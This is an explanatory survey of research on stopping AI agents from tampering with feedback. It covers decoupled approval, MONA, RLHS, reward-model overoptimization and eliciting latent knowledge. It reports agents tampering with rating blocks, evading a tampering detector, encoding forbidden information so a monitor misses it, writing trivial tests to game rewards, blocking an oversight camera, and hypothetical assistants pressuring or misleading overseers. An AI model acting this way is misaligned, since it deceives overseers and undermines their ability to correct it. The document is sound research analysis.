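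Uesato and colleagues ran the decoupled policy-gradient method 100 times on this problem from random starting preferences. In 95 runs, the agent favoured work at least 80% of the time, which never happened with the coupled version. They also tested both versions on 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions each. Training counted as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied its ratings. Decoupled training succeeded on all the problems and coupled training on 35%.

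Drawing the two actions independently isn't always enough, as Uesato and colleagues found with Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and updates it only when the overseer rates that action. While the policy favours tampering, both draws are likely to be tampering. The estimate for tampering therefore comes mostly from periods when ratings were inflated, and the estimate for work mostly from periods when they weren't. Querying the overseer about tampering doesn't cause the inflation, but the two are correlated over a training run. Making each update larger in proportion to how unlikely the query was corrects for this. With the correction, the agent favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without it and none with coupled Q-learning.

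### When tampering favours itself

Suppose that tampering adds only 3 points, but only to ratings of tampering. Work now averages 1 and tampering averages $3p$, so tampering wins once $p$ exceeds one third. This smaller offset does harm that the offset of 10 didn't, because it isn't shared. In general, if work's true rating is higher by $g$ and tampering raises its own rating by $e$ more than it raises work's, decoupled training favours tampering when

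$$p > \frac{g}{e}.$$

Training then pushes the agent further from this threshold, so an agent that rarely tampers at first will learn to tamper less, and one that tampers often will learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues accept that their equal-offset assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that some guarantee would still hold if such "self-aggrandizing" actions were rare enough, but they don't prove it.

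Other departures from the assumption are milder. If tampering replaces every rating with a 10, both actions get a 10 whenever the agent tampers, and work's average lead over tampering shrinks to $1-p$. Training never favours tampering in this case, but the agent learns less from the ratings as tampering becomes more common.

People are unlikely to raise all their ratings equally. In the earlier assistant example, pressure raised the overseer's rating of the pressuring report from 1 to 10 and lowered their rating of the honest one from 7 to 4. Here $g$ is 6 and $e$ is 12, so decoupled training would favour pressure once the assistant applied it more than half the time. The threshold is the same for Christiano's approval-directed assistant, but there $p$ was the assistant's own prediction, whereas in decoupled training $p$ is how often the assistant actually applies pressure. Designers can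 try to keep that frequency low by starting from a well-behaved model.

When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced their work on the forum LessWrong, one reader worried about relying on a handwritten model of what counts as reliable feedback. The equal-offset assumption is a good reason for this worry, since a designer who gets it wrong may not notice any problem in the ratings.

### The REALab experiment

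Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulator that stores feedback in blocks the agent can push. A program standing in for the overseer writes each rating to the blocks. In the main task, *Unlock Door*, the agent moves through a 3D room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door, which the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

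The researchers generated the approval ratings without human raters. They first trained an agent on secure rewards that didn't pass through the blocks, then used its estimates of each action's long-term value as the ratings. The ratings contained no penalty for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the rating the agent read ever differed from the one the program wrote by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
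|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went for the blocks and mostly ignored the apples. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled policy-gradient training matched that figure, as one would expect if it had removed the incentive.

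Most of the improvement over the standard agent came before decoupling. The coupled approval agents were already short-sighted, so they didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks. They collected apples as intended, but when their route passed a block, they picked it up or threw it to get a higher rating. Decoupling removed much of this tampering. In the Q-learning version, leaving out the correction for unlikely queries raised tampering from 12% to 19%.

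These results are averages over only two training runs with different random seeds. For the approval agents, tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the reductions of 12 and 14 points look real. The policy-gradient agents' returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart.

The detector, a neural network trained to recognize tampering, penalized the agent for suspected tampering and ended the episode if the estimated probability exceeded 50%. It caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. When the researchers added the same detector to the agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6% to 2%. A detector therefore seems useful for reducing accidents, but much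 less reliable against an agent that benefits from evading it.

Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, *Seek-Avoid*, where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The researchers had trained the source of the ratings to avoid tampering. The approval agents tampered in 1–3% of episodes whether or not their ratings were decoupled, compared with 68% for the standard agent. If an overseer reliably disapproves of tampering and the best route offers few chances for it, short-sighted training on approval may be enough without decoupling.

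REALab also suits the method in some ways. Moving the blocks can shift all later ratings by a constant or disturb the current one, but it can't permanently raise the ratings of one particular action. Uesato and colleagues say that the equal-offset assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab, but the most troublesome kind of corruption is largely missing. Agents that learned by imitation had more trouble because their blocks encoded the number of the action to copy. A constant shift changed which action they were told to copy, whereas it leaves the differences between approval ratings unchanged.

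Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" test, meaning that failure is a serious warning but success doesn't show that a method is safe elsewhere. Agents could do the tasks without noticing the blocks, and they never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far away, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. An assistant that works with people isn't separated from its overseer in this way, because it needs to learn how those people react in order to help them.

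### Replacing the simulated overseer with a person

The simulated overseer could rate any action instantly and accurately. A human overseer would have to judge actions the agent didn't take by imagining consequences that nobody will observe, and the proof requires those judgements to be accurate when uncorrupted. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, but the amount of feedback may be less of an obstacle than that suggests, since Uesato and colleagues cite studies in which agents learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

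People would probably find it easier to rate larger actions, such as sending a robot to a certain place, than individual motor commands. But a larger action can contain more tampering. For example, an instruction to a lower-level controller might start a long series of movements that ends with the controller interfering with the overseer. Short-sighted training alone wouldn't discourage this if the inflated rating arrived within the same action, so decoupling matters more as actions get larger, although judging the alternatives also gets harder.

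### Language models

When a language model acts by writing, the overseer usually has to read the text to rate it. Decoupling can stop a reply the model has already sent from inflating its own rating, for instance by putting the user in a generous mood, but the rated reply can still flatter the person who reads it. The flattery raises only that reply's rating, so the offsets don't cancel. *Counterfactual oracles*, a related design for question-answering systems, avoid this by never training on an answer that a human supervisor has seen.

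Hahm and colleagues' reward model gave a bonus to responses mentioning AI, which is also an offset attached to particular answers. The researchers didn't test decoupled approval, but drawing a second response to rate wouldn't remove this bonus, because the bonus is attached to whichever response is rated.

Later experiments on language models seem to have tested only related ideas. Africa and Ting use "decoupling" to mean that the grade a model gives its own work doesn't count as its reward. Their method removes the agent from the rating process entirely, whereas decoupled approval accepts that the agent can influence the rating.

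*MONA* includes a closer test that it calls conceptually related to decoupled approval. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized invented loan applications, and a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. A frozen model then decided on each loan from the summary alone, and the quality of its decision served as the summary's rating. Although the model in training had no control over the frozen one, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on these hints. The rating depended on what the summary caused another model to do, though not on the trained model's own later actions.

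## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Making the agents short-sighted removed most of the tampering in REALab, even before decoupling was added. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this idea into MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method for longer tasks. Each action receives credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing in training from preparing a manipulation that raises its reward at a later step.

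The researchers use "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns a high reward but the designer wouldn't want. In *single-step* reward hacking, one bad action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters its user. *Multi-step* reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would work alone. For example, an agent might weaken a test now and exploit it later. Such plans are harder to catch because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no person has seen. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacking even when the overseer can't recognize it, and leaves single-step hacking to other methods.

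### Where the agent's foresight comes from

At step $t$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_t$ that maximizes the expected value of

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j),$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum gives the present action credit for every later reward it makes possible. MONA replaces the sum with a single number from the overseer:

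$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without approval, this would be the same as setting $\gamma$ to zero, and the agent would have no reason to prepare for later steps. Adding approval lets the agent learn long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

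Suppose an assistant sends its overseer ten weekly reports, and an honest report earns 7 points each time. In the first week, it could add remarks that make the overseer distrust anyone who criticizes the project. The remarks look out of place and lower that week's score to 5, but they raise each of the next nine scores to 9. Ordinary training without discounting favours the remarks, because they bring the total to 5 + 81 = 86, compared with 70 for honesty. MONA favours honesty, because only the first week's score counts towards training the first report, and 7 is higher than 5.

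Approval can come from people's ratings, a reward model or another AI system. Because training can happen offline, the overseer could commission a research project before rating an action. The agent may explain its action before the rating, although this gives it more room to mislead. But the overseer should not base the rating on what happened after the agent acted.

RLHF already comes close to this when people rate a chatbot's replies one at a time. The flattery that such training can produce is a single-step problem, so MONA wouldn't remove it.

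### What the theorem rules out

The researchers' main theorem compares what the agent has an incentive to control under the two methods. In the causal influence diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, this path starts at every action:

action → resulting state → later states → later rewards

The agent may therefore have a reason to control every later state and reward. In the diagram for MONA, the action still affects later states, but those states no longer lead to anything the agent is maximizing. The only paths that reach its score are short:

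action → resulting state → this step's reward and approval

By the path criterion, an agent choosing an action under MONA has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It may know how to set up a future manipulation, but the manipulation wouldn't raise the score for its current action.

The agent can still influence the approval it receives, so it has a reason to mislead the overseer within the present step. If the pressuring report from the earlier example sways the overseer as they read it, MONA would reinforce the pressure just as ordinary training would. The theorem rules out a reason to prepare the overseer for next week's rating, but not a reason to influence this week's.

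The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A model might still pursue long-term goals that it picked up in some other way. One critic gives the example of a ten-year-old who follows a thirty-year career plan, even though the child has had at most ten years in which to be rewarded for anything.

A shorter horizon doesn't always lead to a less effective plan. The researchers construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, the maximum, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An action that looks good in the short term can turn out to be the right start for a long plan, and that plan could be harmful. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for reward hacks, but they can't prove that none will occur.

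### Three experiments

The DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Agents received the same feedback at each step under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards reinforce earlier actions. The comparison matters because designers sometimes hope that rating every step will be enough to keep an agent from using dishonest methods.

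#### Writing tests and then code

In the programming task, the agent, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a problem, wrote ten tests for its solution, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The code's score was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agent could therefore make the coding step easier by writing trivial tests. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

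After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training had learned to exploit this. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its code often returned a constant. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function and wrote more varied tests.

Over ten runs of each method, agents trained the ordinary way earned more of the reward the agents could see, but MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA agents also tried writing weak tests during training, but they got no credit for those tests when the easy code that followed was rewarded.

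The agent could still use a single-step hack, writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, even when the tests were good. The length penalty discourages this, so the result depends partly on whether the designer anticipated the most obvious remaining trick.

#### Summarizing and deciding on loans

The previous section's experiment with a frozen decision-maker came from the loan task. In the main version, the same agent summarized the application and then made the decision from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

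The MONA agents reached roughly this limit. The agents with ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor imposed almost no penalties on either group. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The scores of the agents with ordinary training fell sharply, while those of the MONA agents barely changed, which confirms that only the agents with ordinary training were using nationality. Their summaries were passing on information about it that the monitor had failed to detect.

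In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded open mentions of nationality, and the agent still didn't mention it openly. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to do so before this training began, so the penalty may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. An agent can therefore learn to use forbidden information without stating it even if nobody trains it against a monitor.

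The researchers also checked whether this was a multi-step hack by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of the original model. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy also made good use of the hidden information, so writing the right summary was nearly enough to succeed. Later, success depended more on the agent also making the decision, which suggests that its two steps had become coordinated.

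#### Blocking a camera

In the third task, *Camera Dropbox*, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view, it can put both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the agent can lose at most half a point by taking the extra steps, which is less than the 1 point it earns for the second box.

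The researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, then added varying amounts of random error. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box. When the researchers lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well without hacking for at least one horizon length.

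Approval doesn't have to be perfect because the overseer can often correct a mistake at the next step. If they wrongly approve of opening a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, they can then approve of going back. But in Camera Dropbox, very inaccurate approval led to more hacking than no approval, though without approval the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task.

When the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, it unlearned the habit, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely look further ahead. Designers can't rely on this in practice, because they would need to know how many steps the shortest hack takes to choose a safe horizon.

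### Where approval gets its information

The theorem assumes that nothing after the present step affects the approval. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, later states affect the approval and the assumption fails. The agent then has a reason to influence those states, even though it still optimizes only one step.

The frozen decision-maker in the loan task did this. A neutral summary allows an average decision score of at most 0.4, while one that conveys nationality allows up to 1. If the decision's score is used as the summary's approval, conveying nationality can raise that approval by up to 0.6 within a single step, so the agent had a reason to hint at it.

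*MONA* describes several ways to construct approval, from the safest to one that recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in how much the outcome can affect the rating:

| How the overseer sets approval | What the agent could exploit |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Mistakes in the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Mistakes about what will be useful |
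| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't reveal |
| Finishes the task themselves, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the score | Ways to nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and rates the result | Most of what ordinary training would reward |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world and uses its total reward | Everything that ordinary training would reward |

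The researchers expect that the best form of approval will often be the overseer's prediction of how useful an action will be, because people can judge many plans they couldn't carry out themselves. The main experiments used this form of approval.

The prediction market is a useful test case because it gives its forecast before the agent acts and nobody observes the real outcome. If traders notice that a loan summary conveys nationality, they will correctly predict a high score but have no reason to explain why. The overseer then approves a hack without understanding it. An internal approval model could fail in the same way if its designers trained it to predict final scores, so the source of the information behind approval matters as much as where approval is computed.

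#### The case for showing overseers the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend nearly the opposite. They point out that an AI can influence the forecasts on which people base their ratings. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If a chatbot falsely says that one does, the shopper will be happier at the end of the conversation than if it had told the truth, but will be disappointed after buying the television.

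Liang and colleagues' method simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the rater the result before the rating. A separate model of the world produces that result without relying on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by claiming it has 8K resolution. They trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers and measured how well each purchase met the customer's needs. A purchase that failed to meet them scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0.

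When training used immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell below zero. Using simulated outcomes instead raised both, and the purchases had positive value on average. In a study with human participants, training with simulated outcomes also improved both their satisfaction and the value they got.

The two findings are compatible because the shopping and loan tasks fail for different reasons. A shopper's forecast is easy to corrupt, but anyone can check afterwards whether the television has 8K resolution. In the loan task, the outcome score rewards the behaviour the designer wants to prevent, so showing more outcomes makes the problem worse. The DeepMind researchers accept that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, but argue that for superhuman systems it would be safer to use forecasts and deal with single-step hacking by other means, such as tools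 that help people evaluate difficult work. That seems right when an agent can make bad outcomes look good, but when outcomes are simple and hard to fake, ignoring them discards the best evidence against a misleading report.

### Learned approval in the camera world

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour. A real overseer would usually need a learned model instead. Heath began testing approval from learned models in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026).

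Heath first reran the simple version of the experiment, which calculates the best action for each position directly. For neural networks, he confirmed the original contrast using results that the DeepMind researchers had released, without repeating their full training. He then added approval with random errors, approval with systematic errors, and approval from learned classifiers. The learned version used one classifier to predict the probability of intended behaviour and another to predict the probability of hacking. The approval for an action was the difference between the two probabilities.

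The trials also varied how many steps agents optimized over (one or four) and how many examples the classifiers learned from (512 or 2,048). Some trials calibrated the classifiers by adjusting their predicted probabilities to match how often each behaviour occurred. The table compares the best calibrated run with the released results.

| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
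|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

None of the learned-approval settings brought back frequent hacking, but this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it. The best agent usually failed to put any box into the hole. Its average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.5 for an agent that achieves nothing for 50 steps, so it probably ran out of time in most episodes.

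Heath's agents also trained for just 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or a hacking one. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have prevented hacking only because their signal was too weak to teach the agent anything.

The design is also limited because a classifier that predicts hacking needs examples correctly labelled as hacking. A program can easily label them in a grid world by checking whether the camera is blocked. But MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognize the hack, and this way of learning approval doesn't test that.

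### What short-sightedness costs

MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximize the total. Some of the loss is intentional, since part of the reward comes from hacks. But MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer who agreed would have disapproved of the move, and a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it.

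An agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after it. The DeepMind researchers prove that an agent earns at least as much as the expert if it always takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. For example, if the expert would usually take an action worth 6 in total but can see that another is worth 8, the agent takes the better one, and it can improve on the expert in the same way at every step.

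They also prove that MONA could earn the maximum possible reward if the overseer had perfect foresight. But if the reward is faulty, an overseer who perfectly foresaw that reward would approve of blocking the camera. So the overseer has to forecast whether an action will lead to what they want, even when that predicts the reward less accurately.

Designers can give up some protection to improve performance by letting the agent optimize over several steps and using approval for anything later. They can also treat a larger piece of work as one step. Both changes allow more planning that the overseer hasn't approved. The researchers advise keeping each step well below the size at which a single action could do unacceptable harm, which could severely restrict a very capable agent. Some valuable tasks may also be hard to divide into pieces that anyone can judge separately.

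Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a way to discourage unfamiliar schemes without shortening the agent's horizon. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive a large penalty, $-L$. Once it is used to high rewards, it has a lot to lose by trying something new. For instance, if a scheme offers 1 extra point and $L$ is 1,000, a 0.1% chance of the penalty cancels the gain. When the agent's expected reward falls below a set level, a trusted mentor takes over.

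They prove that the agent's average performance approaches at least that of its best mentor, and that the agent's own policy will never cause an event of any sufficiently simple, checkable type unless a mentor has caused one before. This restricts the agent to what its mentors have done, much as MONA restricts it to what its overseer can foresee. But the result is theoretical, while MONA has worked in small experiments with language models.

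In 2025, the DeepMind researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and should improve their monitoring first. But they warned against using a weak monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, and compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which lets the resistant bacteria survive. An agent trained this way may continue the bad behaviour but stop showing signs of it. They suggested using MONA earlier where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

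## How an internal approval model can fail

Most of the designs so far replace at least some of the overseer's later verdicts with a forecast or model of the overseer's judgement. This gives the agent less reason to influence the overseer, but it makes the quality of the agent's work depend on that forecast or model.

Suppose the assistant that reports on a project thinks of a third plan, which is to pad the report with figures and descriptions of checks without ever saying whether the project is on schedule. Its approval model learned from ratings of earlier reports, in which detail usually accompanied careful work, so it gives the padded report a 9.

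| Plan | Real value | Rating recorded afterwards | Modelled present approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pressuring report | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Padded report | 1 | 3 | 9 |

An assistant that maximizes the recorded rating still applies pressure. The assistant with the internal model rejects pressure, as its designers hoped, but sends the padded report because 9 is more than 7. It exploits a weakness in the model instead of one in the overseer. The overseer gets 1 point of real value from the padded report, compared with 2 from the pressuring report. But their judgement is intact, so they rate the padded report 3, whereas the pressuring report would have left a 10 on the record. Anyone who compares the 3 with the model's 9 can see that something is wrong.

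### Search finds the model's errors

An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many plans tends to pick one that its model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much this hurts performance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores (the *gold reward*) as the truth. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the larger model's choices between pairs of responses, then optimized language models against the proxies. One of their methods, *best-of-n*, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, much as the assistant chooses among plans.

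As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which tracks how far the responses have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward is approximately

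$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly errors eat into the gain. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it reaches its maximum of 1 at about 150 responses and is down to 0.66 at 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

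Random errors alone wouldn't produce this decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected true value 2 points above average. Search yields only half the apparent gain, but more search never lowers the expected true value. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must grow as the search reaches unfamiliar responses. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was always true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The padded report exploits the same kind of error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount does no such damage, because it still ranks them correctly.

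The gold standard in this experiment was a model, so the results don't account for human errors of judgment. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

#### What newer experiments found

In more recent work, the true (gold) reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against proxies built on the same two model families, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original behaviour. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. But the gold reward never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, which the researchers attribute to the penalty.

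The models learned whatever behaviour their proxy scored too highly. Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests. The Llama proxy gave high scores to displays of diligence. Models trained against it left 67% or 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

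Both proxies also failed to detect sycophancy, scoring answers about equally whether or not they repeated a user's mistaken suggestion. But the models didn't become more sycophantic, because sycophancy didn't raise their scores. By the same reasoning, an approval model that can't recognize pressure does little harm unless it scores pressure higher than honesty, which would give the assistant a reason to apply pressure.

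Developers also train models with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade it too. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. It still fell 16.4 points when the researchers left out a random selection of roughly half the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time.

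A better judge helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected a training judge's finding that a model had newly learned to satisfy a criterion. In medicine, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but the two judges made the same kinds in almost the same proportions. Both, for example, accepted answers that met only part of a requirement or that were on topic without making the required point. Adding a second judge may therefore help less than it seems to.

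Even with the strong judge, training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges comparing answers without it preferred the original model's. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a judge could apply them correctly and still favour worse answers. An approval model has the same weakness if it accurately represents an incomplete list of what the overseer wants.

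Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples may not reveal these problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on such tests than those that score immediately, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model optimizes against them.

#### How much search the data can support

Designers can limit the damage by limiting the search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified setting where the true values of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

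$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the original behaviour, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $\sigma = p = 1$ and no limit on search, the gain is at most 3.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, the data can't support further gains, and more search mainly risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

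In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, the actual gains followed this pattern closely. But the limit applies to averages, so it doesn't rule out an occasional very harmful plan. An approval model that prevents hacking may also still not work well. Heath's learned approval prevented hacking but barely taught the agents their task.

### Learning what people labelled instead of what is good

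An approval model can also fit its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong thing. The assistant's model might learn that a good report is one that received a high label, just as Demski's bridge-building classifier might learn to recognize only what people labelled as bridge-building.

A commenter on *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a related mistake, in which an AI might learn to produce whatever *causes* people to label something as a good example. It might then create stimuli that would hijack the brain of anyone who saw them, and it would do so even if nobody was left to see them.

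*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a similar problem with an imaginary vault. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some actions would make the camera show a convincing picture of the diamond after a thief has taken it. The designers therefore train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

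The reporter might learn either of two methods. A *direct translator* converts what the AI knows about the vault into terms people understand. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but if a plan would fool people into thinking the diamond is safe, the simulator reports that it is safe.

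When labels contain mistakes, training that rewards agreement with them favours the simulator over the translator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 examples, a perfect translator disagrees with the labels 100 times, while a perfect simulator reproduces every mistake.

An approval model that simulates a person can fail if the simulated person sees too little. If the assistant's model learned from people who read only finished reports, it predicts how a report will look to such a reader. It will give a high score to a report that skilfully hides a delay, so the assistant has a reason to hide delays, even though it gains nothing from changing a real person's mind. If the simulated overseer also knew everything the assistant knows about the project, hiding the delay wouldn't help.

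Demski's remedy of asking people about imaginary worlds is one way for them to judge the AI's hypotheses about what they want. The AI would also try to anticipate these judgements when choosing among hypotheses. In the assistant's case, people could consider an imaginary company where nobody has ever rated a report. They would still call an honest report there good, but a model that had learned "received a high label" would classify no report there as good. Because the two hypotheses disagree about this company, people can say which one they meant.

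Imaginary cases might also help to separate the translator from the simulator. The designers could stipulate that the camera shows a diamond but a thief has taken the real one, so people would know the right answer. But the AI would have to match the stipulated facts to its own internal description of the vault, which is what the translator was supposed to learn. Demski also isn't sure exactly how the method would work.

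Another approach is to train the reporter to favour the translator even when both methods fit the labels. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a translator has to use that state. But the simulator can use the internal state like a random number to pick one of the situations consistent with the video, then answer as though that situation were real. Its answers then vary as much as required without becoming any more truthful.

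### Whether the agent would look for errors

An agent could find the approval model's errors by accident or by looking for them. Turner argues that an agent built to satisfy an evaluator will look for such errors. He assumes that the agent cares only about the score, that some of its possible plans would badly mislead the evaluator, and that it is capable enough to find those plans. He is about 95% confident that designers won't be able to build an evaluator that withstands an agent of similar intelligence.

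He illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing what she would *evaluate* as hard work. At first, both children behave well. But the second child studies how his mother evaluates plans, and notices that she rates them higher if they involve spending time near a gym teacher she has a crush on. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a meaningless series of scribbles that makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million, while the first child would have no reason to look for such things.

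Turner's argument applies even if the agent tampers with nothing. The evaluator can be a mathematical function, or a prediction of what Albert Einstein would say after thinking about the plan. An internal approval model is therefore no defence by itself. Turner accepts that an approval-directed agent with only a few simple actions would mostly avoid the problem, but he expects it to arise once an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of English.

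Making the evaluator smarter along with the agent may not help. People often find it easier to judge a plan than to think of one, but Turner doubts that this holds when the plan's author knows how the judge works and wants to mislead them.

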